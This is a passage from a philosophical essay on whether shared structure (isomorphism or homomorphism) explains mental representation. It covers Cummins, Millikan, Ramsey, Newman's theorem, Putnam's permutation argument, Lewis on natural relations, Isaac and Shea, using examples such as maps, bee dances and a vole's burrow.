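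Cummins thought this harmless, because on his view a representation is not yet about anything in particular. Only its use on some occasion, which he called its *application*, is about something, namely the target. The content of the application is that the representation fits the target. When the woman uses the map to get across town, the target is the town's streets, and the application is correct if the map has their structure. This is also why representations help to explain behaviour, since she reaches the hospital because her map can stand in for the streets.

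It also suggests how error could come in degrees. Suppose the mapmaker forgets the line between the park and the bridge. The five junctions make ten pairs, and the map is right about nine of them. We can say how wrong the map is, and where. We can also predict that the mistake will matter only if the market is closed, when the woman will wrongly conclude that she cannot get to the hospital. Perception seems to be like this. Someone may see a room roughly as it is but misjudge the distance to the far wall, and it would be odd to say simply that her perception is false. Strictly, though, two structures are either isomorphic or not, so a theory of graded error also needs a measure of mismatch. Counting pairs is one, but it may not be the best if some streets are much busier than others.

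Some errors come from the type of map rather than from a mistake in drawing it. If a type of map shows streets as lines without arrows, no map of that type can show that a street is one-way. Cummins allowed for errors like this, which a system cannot avoid because of the limits of its representational scheme.

Millikan thinks the theory leaves out choices we must make before we can compare a map's structure with a town's. Objects have a structure only when taken together with a relation, so we must first decide which marks on the map, and which relations among them, to consider. We also need a rule for pairing the marks with things in the town. Cummins wrote as if a map either matched Chicago or did not, but there is no answer until someone makes these choices.

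Her point also affects how we measure error. Suppose a second mapmaker draws all five lines but swaps the names of the market and the park. Without its labels, this map still matches the town perfectly, since both are rings of five dots. So if any isomorphism will do, it counts as more accurate than the map with a missing line. But anyone who goes by the names will get only six of the ten pairs right. With the market closed, she will walk to the park and look for a nonexistent street to the hospital.

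Cummins could count the names as part of the map's structure. But then something must tie the name "market" to the market, and the ring cannot do this, because it looks the same from every junction. Millikan holds that content depends on the rule by which evolution or learning has designed the user to read the representation. She objects that on Cummins's theory an application can be correct even though the system that relies on it breaks down, for instance because the representation is upside down from the user's point of view. This objection is serious, since the fact that a map could guide someone who read it differently does not explain what this traveller does.

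She also points out that the shared structure can lie in a system of representations rather than in a single one. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find nectar, and turning a dance through 20 degrees changes the indicated direction by 20 degrees. A single dance has little structure compared with a map of Chicago, but the range of possible dances shares structure with the range of directions. Shepard and Chipman's isomorphism was of this type, since it related many inner states to many shapes.

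### Resemblance and its critics

Shared structure is a kind of resemblance, and philosophers have long been suspicious of explaining representation by resemblance. One obvious difficulty is that nothing in the brain is orange when someone pictures an orange. Cummins made this objection in 1989, before he turned to structure. Gerard O'Brien answers it in *Rehabilitating resemblance*, a section of his essay *How Does Mind Matter?* (2016), which defends a theory he developed with Jon Opie. He argues that the objection applies only to first-order resemblance, in which two things share a property such as colour, and not to second-order resemblance, which is a match of relations like the one Shepard and Chipman described.

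Nelson Goodman's objections in *Languages of Art* (1968) are harder to answer. Everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. Resemblance also always goes both ways, yet a painting may represent the Duke of Wellington without the Duke representing the painting. Cars from the same assembly line are very alike, but none is a picture of the others. Goodman concluded that no degree of resemblance is enough for representation.

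Isomorphism has the same defects. If the map is isomorphic to the streets, the streets are isomorphic to the map, and each is isomorphic to itself. Some philosophers have therefore turned to homomorphism, which can send several objects to one and so allows some asymmetry. The mapmaker who drew one of four friends twice made five dots that cover all four people, but the four people cannot cover all five dots if each person is matched with only one. Morgan adds that homomorphism need not be transitive either, but on the usual definition it is, because applying two structure-preserving mappings in turn also preserves structure. It is still reflexive, since everything maps onto itself. Replacing isomorphism with homomorphism therefore does not by itself meet the objection.

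Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, gives a better reply. On his view, homomorphism determines only what something could represent, or its potential content. Something else, such as a person's intention or a causal connection, determines its actual target. The Duke does have the structure required to represent the painting, but nobody uses him that way. This separation also allows for misrepresentation, as it does for Cummins, because the actual target may not be among the things that the structure fits. The drawback is that shared structure no longer explains representation on its own, and the account is naturalistic only if whatever determines the target is too.

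O'Brien thinks representation involves a vehicle, an object and an act of interpretation, but the interpreter need not be a mind. The vehicle only has to change how the system is disposed to act towards the object. In a thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the air warms or cools, and this switches a heater on or off. The order of the strip's possible curvatures matches the order of possible temperatures, but it matches the order of many other things equally well. O'Brien argues that the curvatures represent temperatures, rather than any of these other things, because the thermostat acts on the temperature of the air. The resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature represents.

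The direction of causation alone can't explain the asymmetry. A rat's inner map responds to the layout of its surroundings, which don't respond to the map. But in a thermostat, the strip responds to the air, and the air also responds to the strip through the heater. If the strip represents the temperature and not the reverse, that must be because the device relies on the strip to control the temperature. Whether such reliance can explain everything this theory needs it to is a question for theories of use, of which Shea's is the most developed.

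### Models and mere detectors

If use has to be added in any case, it could be added to information, as Dretske did. William Ramsey objects in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that models function as representations and detectors do not. Morgan explains the reasoning with an example about kidneys. If a physiologist told us that kidneys use representations to filter blood, we would ask what the representations add to the ordinary account of how blood passes through the kidney. Ramsey asks the same question about psychological theories. He thinks a state counts as a representation only if it is about something, can misrepresent it, and plays a causal role to which its content is relevant. A theory that posits representations must show how a mechanism could do all this without someone inside to interpret it.

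Ramsey thinks detectors fail the test. An automatic tap has an infrared sensor that responds to hands, but the sensor just turns on the water, as the handle does on an ordinary tap. Saying that the sensor represents hands does not help explain how the tap works. Ramsey also rejects Dretske's suggestion that a detector becomes a representation when a system comes to use it because of what it detects. Someone may plant a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench in the afternoon. She relies on the way the shadow depends on the sun's position, but only for shade. Using the shadow to tell the time would be a further use.

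His example of a model is a toy car with an S-shaped groove in it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels, so the car steers itself along an S-shaped road. The groove stands in for the road without anyone having to interpret it, and the car stays on the road because the two have the same shape. On a road with a different bend, the car would go off at the point where the two shapes differ, and the mismatch would explain the failure.

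Ramsey thought that the older theories in cognitive science, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, contain genuine models, while newer theories based on networks of nerve cells mostly contain detectors. If the newer theories are right, he argued, psychology will have gone back to something like behaviourism, and we will have to revise the belief that we have mental states about the world.

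Many of Ramsey's critics reply that neural networks contain models too. Morgan cites a standard account of how the brain keeps track of where the eyes are pointing. In this account, a network of cells can settle into any of a series of stable patterns of activity, and the series corresponds to the range of eye positions. The brain's motor systems also seem to contain models that predict the results of a movement. These are mainstream theories in neuroscience, so Ramsey's prediction looks weak even if his distinction is sound.

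### Detectors as simple models

Morgan's deeper objection is to the distinction between models and detectors. Ramsey's argument shows that a tree's dependence on the sun can be useful without informing anyone. It does not show that a useful detector never informs the system that contains it. Fruit flies have temperature-sensitive cells that help them avoid heat, and the cells may do this by informing the fly where the heat is. Models can also be useful without serving as representations, since a person who used a model only as a paperweight would not be using it as a representation. If an advocate of models adds that the system must use them to deal with the thing modelled, an advocate of detectors can add the same condition.

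Detectors also share structure with what they detect. The activity of the fly's cells varies with the temperature, so relations among levels of activity mirror relations among temperatures. Morgan thinks the same is true of any measuring instrument. A car's fuel gauge distinguishes many levels of fuel and a warning light distinguishes only two conditions, but he sees the light as a less discriminating instrument of the same kind.

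He then compares Dretske's theory with that of the psychologist C. R. Gallistel. For Gallistel, one system represents another if there is a homomorphism between them that is sustained by causal influence from the second system and helps to guide behaviour towards it. Dretske requires a state that depends on some condition and guides behaviour because of this dependence. If the dependence always brings a homomorphism, the two accounts cover the same cases. Both include the inner clocks that keep animals in step with day and night. Neither should include the clock of a Somalian cavefish, whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years. It runs on a 47-hour cycle and helps to regulate the fish's metabolism, but it no longer follows anything outside the fish.

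Models don't have a clear advantage in explaining misrepresentation either. A match in structure alone never makes a map wrong, as the incomplete drawing of the four friends showed. If the way a map is used makes it a faulty map of this town when a line is missing, the way the vole's cell is used might equally make it a detector of owls that sometimes responds mistakenly to a hawk.

Yet the amount of structure matters. The vole's cell has two states, firing and silent, which correspond to an owl nearby and no owl. The pairing preserves the relation of being different, but so would the reverse pairing, in which firing goes with no owl. The match therefore adds nothing to the correlation between firing and owls, and it gives the vole nothing to reason with. The fuel gauge's readings have an order, so a driver can tell whether she used more petrol yesterday than today. The street map lets the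 woman find a detour she has never taken. Morgan may be right that we cannot draw a sharp line between these cases. If so, structure cannot separate what represents from what does not, as Ramsey hoped it would. But it can still explain why some representations let an animal work out much more than others.

A representation with a rich structure isn't necessarily mental. Plants have inner clocks that satisfy Gallistel's conditions just as those of animals do, and Ramsey's own example was a toy car. Morgan suspects that philosophers have confused two ideas: a structure that guides behaviour because it matches something, and a model that a person can consult when the thing is absent, as when she counts the windows of her flat while on holiday. The toy car's groove works only while the car is moving along a road. The capacities that first led Craik and others to posit inner models, such as memory,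 planning and imagination, seem to require the second type, and Morgan concludes that a theory of mental representation needs more than detection or shared structure.

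## Why shared structure does not single out what is represented

A woman who counts the windows of her flat from memory is thinking about her own flat, not the identical one upstairs. Suppose she uses an inner model that represents her flat because the two have the same structure. The flat upstairs has that structure too, so the match cannot explain why she is thinking about her own. The problem extends far beyond duplicates, because Newman proved that anything with enough parts has the required structure under some relation or other.

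### Newman's theorem

According to Grattan-Guinness's *Logic, Topology and Physics* (2012), Newman heard the Cambridge lectures that became part of Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* and helped Russell prepare two of its chapters. In December 1927 Newman gave a talk objecting to the book's claim that we know only the world's structure, and he published it the following April.

The objection depends on a theorem that takes only a few lines to prove. Let *A* be a set with a relation *R*, and let *B* be any set with the same number of members. We assume nothing about relations among the members of *B*. Since the sets are the same size, we can pair off their members one to one. Let *f* be the function that takes each member of *A* to its partner in *B*, and let *f*⁻¹ take each member of *B* back to its partner in *A*. Now define a relation *S* on *B* by copying *R* across. For any *u* and *v*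 in *B*,

*S*(*u*, *v*) if and only if *R*(*f*⁻¹(*u*), *f*⁻¹(*v*)).

To check that *f* preserves structure, take any *x* and *y* in *A*, and put *f*(*x*) for *u* and *f*(*y*) for *v*. This gives

*S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) if and only if *R*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*x*)), *f*⁻¹(*f*(*y*))).

Going from *x* to its partner and back gives *x*, so the right-hand side is *R*(*x*, *y*). Therefore *S* holds between two members of *B* exactly when *R* holds between their partners, and *f* is an isomorphism.

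The same proof works for several relations at once, and for relations among three or more things. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, sets out a version in which *B* can be larger than *A*, and the part of *B* made up of the partners of *A*'s members has the structure of *A*. Conversely, *B* must have at least as many members as *A* to contain a copy of it. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, concludes that claiming that some part of the world has a given structure only amounts to claiming that the world contains at least a certain number of things.

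### What was left of Russell's claim

Russell thought that, as with colours, someone who hears the seven notes of a scale can infer that their causes form a series, but not in what respect. By the theorem, any seven things, such as seven teaspoons in a drawer, form a series under some relation. If the listener knows nothing about the relation except that it exists, she knows only that there are at least seven causes.

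Ketland makes the same point with a family example. The physicist Max Born was the grandfather of the singer Olivia Newton-John. If we say only that Born bears some relation to her, we could say the same of him and anyone else.

Newman thought that some questions about structure are real questions, including whether matter consists of atoms. The London Underground map shows each station as a dot, although every station has its own layout of halls and passages. Newman suggested that matter consists of atoms if its structure divides up in a similar way, and he thought the evidence favoured this. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, argue that Russell's theory turns such discoveries into matters of logic. Given enough things, there is always some relation that gives them an atomic structure, so on his theory physicists could discover only how many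 things there are.

Russell conceded at once. In a letter of 24 April 1928, which Grattan-Guinness reprints, he told Newman that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He never published a reply, and Newman's paper attracted little attention until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in the 1980s.

Votsis has since defended Russell, arguing that a fact can be worth discovering even if someone could have derived it without looking. Arithmetic shows that 133 and 123 make 256, but a person who counts two heaps of objects and gets 256 has still learned something about the heaps. Likewise, set theory supplies every possible structure, but we need observation to learn which of them the relations we observe have. If the corresponding relations among the unobserved causes have the same structure, we have learned something about the causes too.

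The comparison with counting does not work, because the heaps could have contained some other number of objects, whereas any seven causes must form a series under some relation. Votsis's further point is better, but it relies on the word "corresponding". If that word picks out particular relations among the causes, we know more about those relations than just their structure; otherwise, the theorem still applies.

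Even if Russell's theory fails, shared structure might still explain representation. Russell had to say what a person could know, and he held that she could not know the relations themselves. A theory of representation can appeal to any fact about the brain and the world, whether or not the person knows it. A small example makes it easier to tell apart the difficulties such a theory faces.

### Four brain states and a burrow

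Suppose tunnels join the four chambers of a vole's burrow in a ring, in the order nest, larder, latrine, porch. The vole's brain has four states that also form a ring. State 1 can change directly to and from states 2 and 4, but not state 3, and the other states follow the same pattern. We would like to say that these states represent the chambers because the two rings match.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the four states with the four chambers. One pairs states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the nest, the latrine, the larder and the porch, respectively. States 1 and 2 are neighbours, but no tunnel joins the nest to the latrine, so this matching is a bad map of the tunnels. However, we can define a relation that holds between the nest and the latrine, the latrine and the larder, the larder and the porch, and the porch and the nest. The matching preserves structure perfectly with respect to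 that relation. By the theorem, we can define such a relation for each of the 24 matchings. So if any relation among the chambers is allowed, shared structure does not rule out any matching.

Suppose, then, that we require the relation between chambers to be that of being joined by a tunnel. The vole's states still match other things as well as they match the burrow. They match dawn, day, dusk and night, just as Newman's four dots matched the seasons as well as they matched his four acquaintances. They also match the chambers' smells, if each chamber has its own smell and the vole can pass directly from one smell to another exactly when a tunnel joins their chambers.

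Russell was aware of this difficulty. He pointed out that geometry is true of numbers as well as of space, because we can interpret its points as sets of numbers. But he thought the spatial interpretation mattered more because it makes geometry part of physics, and so connects it with what we perceive. Demopoulos and Friedman stress that this helps us choose a set of objects, whereas Newman's difficulty is how to choose among the relations on that set once we have it. The appeal to perception also goes beyond shared structure. Cummins accepted that a representation matches many things, since he relied on a separate account of its target.

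A more complicated structure will usually match fewer things. A map of five hundred streets doesn't match the times of day, for example, but it does match every accurate copy of itself. Likewise, when a brain gets its structure from the world through the senses, the intermediate stages tend to share much of that structure, so complexity does little to exclude the smells.

### Eight ways to match one ring

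Suppose it is settled that the states represent these four chambers and that the relation is being joined by a tunnel. State 1 can still go with any of the four chambers. Its neighbours, states 2 and 4, must then go with the two chambers next to that one, in either order, and state 3 must go with the remaining chamber. So 4 × 2 = 8 matchings preserve the structure.

| State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
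|---|---|---|---|
| nest | larder | latrine | porch |
| larder | latrine | porch | nest |
| latrine | porch | nest | larder |
| porch | nest | larder | latrine |
| nest | porch | latrine | larder |
| porch | latrine | larder | nest |
| latrine | larder | nest | porch |
| larder | nest | porch | latrine |

Each chamber appears twice in every column, so we cannot infer from the match which chamber state 1 represents, though we can infer that states 1 and 3 go with chambers on opposite sides of the ring.

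A ring of four chambers has eight automorphisms, or isomorphisms with itself, because we can turn it through zero, one, two or three steps, with or without flipping it over first. If *f* is an isomorphism from the states to the chambers, then applying *f* and then an automorphism *g* of the chambers also gives an isomorphism, and a different one for each *g*. We can reach every isomorphism *h* in this way by choosing *g* to be *f*⁻¹ followed by *h*. So two systems with the same structure have exactly as many isomorphisms between them as either has automorphisms.

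How serious this problem is depends on how symmetrical the structure is. If the states formed a series from weakest to strongest firing, and the chambers a series from shallowest to deepest, only one matching would pair stronger firing with greater depth. But "shallower than" is as good a relation as "deeper than", so the reverse matching, which pairs stronger firing with lesser depth, would also preserve structure. Choosing between the two matchings therefore means choosing which of these relations "stronger than" corresponds to.

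In the ring, a few connections of another kind would be enough to single out one matching. If something ties state 1 to the nest, two matchings remain, one for each direction round the ring. If something also ties state 2 to the larder, only one remains, and the structure then determines which chambers go with states 3 and 4. Structure can therefore determine the remaining matches once some are fixed, but it can't fix the first ones.

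### Why homomorphism makes matters worse

Some philosophers, like Shea, require only a homomorphism. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, develops a theory on which a mental state represents an external system exactly when a homomorphism maps the elements of the state to those of the system. She recognises that there will always be more than one such system and calls this the *uniqueness problem*. She spends much of her dissertation answering it, but admits that there is one version her answers to the others do not solve.

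This looser condition keeps all the old rivals and adds new ones. In the vole's ring, states 1 and 3 have the same neighbours and are not neighbours themselves, so a homomorphism can send both to the nest. It can likewise send states 2 and 4 to the larder. If the relation between chambers is being joined by a tunnel, states 1 and 3 must go to chambers in one opposite pair, and states 2 and 4 to chambers in the other. There are two ways to assign the pairs, and each state can then go to either chamber in its pair. This gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 homomorphisms, compared with 8 isomorphisms.

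If any relation among the chambers is allowed, the number of mappings rises from 24 to 84. The original 24 send the four states to four different chambers. Another 48 send exactly one pair of opposite states to the same chamber, and the remaining 12 send each pair to its own chamber.

The number of things no longer has to match either. A homomorphism can map the whole ring to two chambers with a tunnel between them, or to two towns with a road between them. Russell's listener could count the causes of what she heard, but if all she knew was that a homomorphism mapped a ring of four perceptions to the world, she would know only that the world contained at least two things.

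### Putnam on cats and cherries

A similar difficulty arises for words. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what makes the word "cat" refer to cats. Suppose it refers to cats only because the sentences we accept are true if it does. Let *p* be any *permutation* of the things in the world, which is a one-to-one matching of those things with themselves. We can reinterpret the language so that each name that referred to *x* now refers to *p*(*x*), and each predicate that applied to *x* now applies to *p*(*x*).

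If Nana is a cat, the sentence "Nana is a cat" is true before the change. After the change, "Nana" names *p*(Nana) and "is a cat" applies to *p*(Nana), so the sentence is still true. If *p* swaps Nana with a cherry, the sentence is now about the cherry. Sentences about relations, such as "Nana is on the mat", stay true in the same way. So do longer sentences built with "not", "and" and "every", since *p* leaves nothing in the world out. So no list of true sentences, however long, will show that "cat" refers to cats.

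A sentence can be reinterpreted without changing whether it is true in any possible situation, not just the actual one. Putnam showed this with two invented words, "cat*" and "mat*". In a situation where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat*" applies to cherries and "mat*" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, they apply to cats and mats respectively. In all other situations, they apply to things that make "a cat* is on a mat*" false. This sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as "a cat is on a mat", though in the actual world "cat*" applies to cherries.

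The construction is the same as in Newman's theorem, except that the world serves as both sets. Suppose we have a language for describing the burrow. If we reinterpret it by swapping the nest and the larder, we also have to reinterpret "has a tunnel to" as some other relation to keep our sentences true. But if we move every name one step round the ring, "has a tunnel to" can keep its old meaning, because the move is an automorphism. So even if we knew exactly what the phrase meant, and that all our sentences about tunnels were true, we could not work out from this which chamber was the nest.

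Putnam was attacking a form of realism on which even an ideal theory, the best that evidence could support, might be false. Tim Button explains in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* that Putnam wanted to show that such realists face radical indeterminacy of reference, which he did not accept himself. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, traces the indeterminacy to the assumption that our words refer to whatever makes our whole theory true. Almost any world can make almost any theory true, unless the world contains too few things or the theory is inconsistent. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating the argument, and concludes that something besides the truth of our theories must help determine what our words refer to.

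### The reply from natural relations

Newman showed that we achieve little by excluding relations that are only lists of pairs, as the one we invented for the nest and the latrine may seem to be. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. His example had four events named *a*, α, β and γ, with a relation linking *a* to each of the other three and nothing else. This looks like a mere list, but "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly the same pairs.

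We can do the same for the burrow without using names. Suppose the nest is large and dry, the latrine small and dry, the larder small and damp, and the porch large and damp. Our invented relation holds between two parts of the burrow when they differ in exactly one of these respects. The nest and the latrine differ only in size, for example, and the latrine and the larder only in dampness. This relation has nothing to do with tunnels, but it is real and might matter to a vole.

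Newman concluded that Russell would need to separate important relations from trivial ones. But Russell claimed to know only which things the relations link, and that is the same for every candidate. Importance would therefore have to be a basic and unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar difficulty in 1928 when he tried to define all scientific concepts by structure alone. He proposed a solution much like the one Newman rejected, suggesting that we treat "founded" relations, those that correspond to something we can experience, as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, since a formula that mentions experience in this way is not purely logical.

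Lewis is less troubled by basic differences among relations and properties. He argues that most classes of things are arbitrary collections, and that the few whose boundaries follow real similarities in nature are more "eligible" for our words to refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees. An object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate, but not the worst. The best are the fundamental properties that physicists discover, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils rank lower because defining them in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, and arbitrary collections rank lower still because they would need a far longer one. For Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making our beliefs true and giving our words eligible referents.

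Putnam objected that such a proposal is just more theory. We could reinterpret "eligible" along with all our other words, and the theory of eligibility would still be true. Lewis answers that he is asking for an interpretation whose referents really are eligible, whether or not anyone has a theory about it, rather than one that merely makes his theory of eligibility true. This seems right. A causal theory of reference needs the same answer, since otherwise we could reinterpret the word "cause".

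If the world contains distinguished relations, claims about its structure are no longer trivial. Ketland gives the example of a world with exactly two basic relations, each holding among three things at a time. The claim that they match the addition and multiplication of ordinary numbers would be strong and almost certainly false.

Natural relations therefore rule out most arbitrary matchings. If the relation made by the tunnels is the only natural one that forms a ring, 8 of the 24 matchings are left. But if differing in exactly one of size and dampness is also a natural relation, another 8 matchings preserve it. Newman foresaw something like this when he said that, even if we could mark off a class of important relations, we would still need evidence that they do not include one for every possible structure, and that our experience of familiar things suggests they might.

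Two different relations can also link the same pairs of things. Suppose air flows between two chambers exactly when a tunnel joins them. Then a map of the tunnels is also a map of the airflow, and both relations are natural by any reasonable standard. Votsis gives a similar example, in which someone paints a line between every two people who know each other. Knowing each other and being joined by a line then link the same pairs of people, so the two relations have the same structure.

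Natural relations also do not rule out the rival sets, because day leads naturally into dusk, and a smell in the nose is a physical event at least as natural as a chamber in the ground. They do not help us choose among the eight matchings in the table either, since all eight preserve the same relation. Adding another natural relation can remove the symmetry, for example if the chambers differ in depth and the states in strength of firing. But we would again have to ask why stronger firing goes with greater depth.

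This reply also needs an account of what makes a relation natural. One could say that a natural relation has to make a causal difference. Tunnels do, since they determine where the vole can go, but so do differences in size and dampness, and the flow of air. A theory of representation then has to explain which of these matter to the states in the vole's brain, and a match of structure does not explain that.

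### Russell's own way out

In his letter, Russell told Newman that he had never really meant to say that we know nothing but structure. He had always assumed that the events we perceive are continuous in space and time with those we do not. In particular, he had assumed a relation, *co-punctuality*, that holds among events sharing a region. We can perceive this relation between our perceptions, and it might also link them to events that nobody perceives. He thought one might get from one end of the universe to the other in a finite number of steps, each between events that overlap in time and place.

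This removes the difficulty about relations by specifying which relation gives the world its structure. It could also provide fixed points, because a person's own perceptions are among the events and other events will differ in how they connect to those perceptions, much as state 1 could have a special tie to the nest. But to do this, Russell had to claim to know what a relation among unperceived events is like, and not only how it arranges them, so he had given up the view that we know only structure.

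Newman had already proposed something of this kind as the best amendment to the theory, but he saw two problems with it. We get the idea of nearness from pairs of perceptions, and we would have to make it general enough to apply inside atoms. And if we can know one such relation directly, it is not clear why we can't know others. He still had doubts in his May 1928 reply to Russell, which Grattan-Guinness also reprints. He wrote that our notion of spatial separation derives from qualities of our perceptions, and that we cannot apply it directly to events that nobody perceives.

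Russell was more explicit in *Human Knowledge* (1948), where he wrote that the relation that orders space and time must come from experience if physics is to be more than pure mathematics. He suggested contiguity or "compresence", the relation between two parts of one experience that occur together. Demopoulos and Friedman complain that he never explained how we come to know that such relations hold beyond experience. The objection seems fair against his theory of knowledge. It matters less to a naturalistic theory of representation, which needs the brain to stand in these relations to things but doesn't need anyone to know that it does. Such a theory still has to choose among the relations, since a brain state is continuous in space and time with the larder, the smell of the larder and the vole's own nose.

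### Isaac's two levels

Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, thinks the objection confuses the conceptual and mathematical levels of a claim of isomorphism. He compares theories of representation with allegories such as *Animal Farm*, which is both a story about animals and a story about politics. Each story must make sense in its own terms, but not every detail of one has a counterpart in the other. In the same way, on the conceptual level, we claim that a representation and its target both have parts and relations, that the relations in one mirror those in the other, and that something explains the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. On the mathematical level, we may build a model of each and prove that the models are isomorphic.

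Isaac argues that Newman and Putnam mistook a feature of some mathematical models, that we can define whatever relations we like on them, for a feature of the things modelled. Even mathematicians do not usually ignore the relations their objects already have. There are as many fractions as whole numbers, so we could rearrange the fractions to match the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. But nobody would conclude that fractions and whole numbers have the same order, because the question is about the order they already have, in which there is another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3.

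Isaac's main example is Hubel and Wiesel's research on the visual cortex of cats. They knew that nerves carry signals from the retina to the cortex, and Isaac thinks this gave them reason to expect a structure-preserving map before they knew which features of the scene it preserved. Spots of light, dark spots and other images had no effect on the cells they recorded from. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, its edge moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells turned out to respond to moving edges at particular angles. Hubel and Wiesel had to find this feature among those that could affect the cell through the eye, and could not just define one to suit it.

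Another of his examples starts from behaviour. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler reported in 1971 that the time people took to judge whether two pictures showed the same object from different angles increased in proportion to the angle between them. The experimenters did not know what the inner states were, but they had chosen which relations among angles and times to compare before they looked for a match. The match was not trivial, because the result could have been different.

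Unlike Lewis, Isaac denies that these relations need any special status in nature. He thinks they are special only because the investigators' methods have already restricted the candidates. When a brain does the representing, he says, physiology, the environment and evolution restrict them. He still holds that we know only the structure of the world, but thinks this knowledge is not trivial, because we know the structure under an interpretation we intend.

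This is a good answer for scientific theories, since scientists can say which relations they mean. It helps less with mental states, because an intended interpretation itself has content, so a naturalistic theory cannot use it to explain where content comes from. The vole has no intentions about how to interpret its own brain states, and if it had any, we would need to explain what they were about. The theory can therefore draw only on physiology, the environment and evolution.

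Those can help single out what is represented. If the wiring of the vole's brain produces state 1 in the nest and state 2 in the larder, it selects one of the eight matchings and makes the invented relations irrelevant. But it does so because the nest causes state 1, not because the two rings are similar. Isaac accepts that representation requires more than the mere existence of an isomorphism. His reply therefore answers the objection for a theory that combines structure with a mechanism, but the objection still refutes one that relies on structure alone.

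The mechanism also leaves the problem of distance that troubles statistical theories. The burrow, its smells and the activity they cause in the nose each provide a ring of four conditions, one for each chamber, so shared structure does not single out one of the three. Putnam later used a similar freedom in matching to argue that every physical system performs every computation. For the vole, the next question is what its brain does with the match, since it uses these states to get to the larder and not to a smell.

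## The view that use or biological function selects what is represented

The vole's four brain states match the chambers of its burrow, the smells of those chambers and the times of day. But only the match with the chambers helps explain how the vole gets from its nest to the larder. Many philosophers conclude that use selects content. On this view, a vehicle represents whatever the system relies or has relied on it to match or indicate.

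A theory of representation needs a standard that a mental state can fail to meet. Philosophers call theories that get this standard from biological functions *teleosemantic*. A function in this sense is an effect that explains why a thing is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals with hearts survived and bred as a result of the pumping. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so it is failing at something.

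### Signals and their consumers

Ruth Millikan set out the most influential theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She distinguishes the device that produces a signal from the device that acts on it, which she calls the signal's *consumer*. In the past, the consumer's response to the signal sometimes helped the system survive and reproduce. The signal represents whatever had to be true of the world for the response to help on those occasions.

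Honeybees that watch a dance at 40 degrees to the vertical fly off at 40 degrees from the direction of the sun, and such flights have helped colonies when there was nectar there. So the dance represents nectar in that direction. If a bee dances at 40 degrees and there is no nectar there, the dance is false. Millikan thinks a simple signal like this both describes where the nectar is and directs the watchers to fly there.

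The theory deals well with two cases that statistical theories could not handle. Drone flies may set off a predator's bee-detecting state more reliably than bees do. But keeping away helps the predator only when the insect can sting, so the state represents bees, or at least stinging insects, and misrepresents drone flies. Hiding helps a vole when an owl is nearby. The pattern of light on the vole's retina does it no harm, so its cell doesn't represent that pattern, however closely the cell's activity correlates with it.

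### How little the isomorphism does

Millikan also requires an isomorphism between signals and what they represent. She has even described this as the basic relation of representing, and said that functions are needed only to explain error. In 2004 she called teleosemantic theories "piggyback theories" because they depend on a more basic account of what representing is. Newman's theorem makes isomorphism look like a weak foundation for such an account. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, replies on her behalf that in her theory functions alone fix content.

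His argument uses a simplified bee dance in which the number of waggles indicates the distance to the nectar. He compares a regular rule with a scrambled one.

| Waggles | Regular rule | Scrambled rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

On the regular rule, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled rule has no simple formula, but it also pairs dances with distances one to one and preserves structure. "One more waggle" corresponds to the relation that links 75 metres to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150 and 150 to 100. Suppose the watching bees had evolved to fly the scrambled distances, and dancers had matched their waggles to the nectar accordingly. The flights would then have succeeded when there was nectar at the scrambled distances, so on Millikan's theory those distances would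 have been the content of the dances. She accepts this, and says that the isomorphism may be as bizarre as we like.

The way the bees react determines what each dance represents, and once each dance has a content, an isomorphism follows automatically. The requirement of an isomorphism therefore rules nothing out. Shea concludes that the objection from the abundance of isomorphisms does not undermine Millikan's theory. This seems right, although it means giving up Millikan's own description of the theory.

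The regular rule does have the advantage of extending to signals that bees may never have used. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees to the vertical, such a dance would still have a content, because the bees' mechanism treats every angle in the same way. Likewise, the regular rule implies that six waggles would mean 50 metres, while the scrambled rule implies nothing about six waggles. But Shea points out that the regular working of the mechanism explains this advantage, and the existence of an isomorphism does not.

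If isomorphisms are so common, it is puzzling that the Survey of India spent years making a map isomorphic to India. Shea observes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched India's towns, mountains and rivers under some mapping. But nobody could have used them to find the way to Delhi.

### Exploited correspondence

Shea's solution is that a map's users can respond to its structure, which matches something they care about. A structural match can help to fix content, but only if the system uses it. He argued for this in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) and developed it in his 2018 book.

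He begins with what the system does. A *task function* is an outcome that a system produces robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping the individual alive. For example, reaching the larder is a task function of the vole if it can get there from any chamber and if finding food there has made it more likely to go back.

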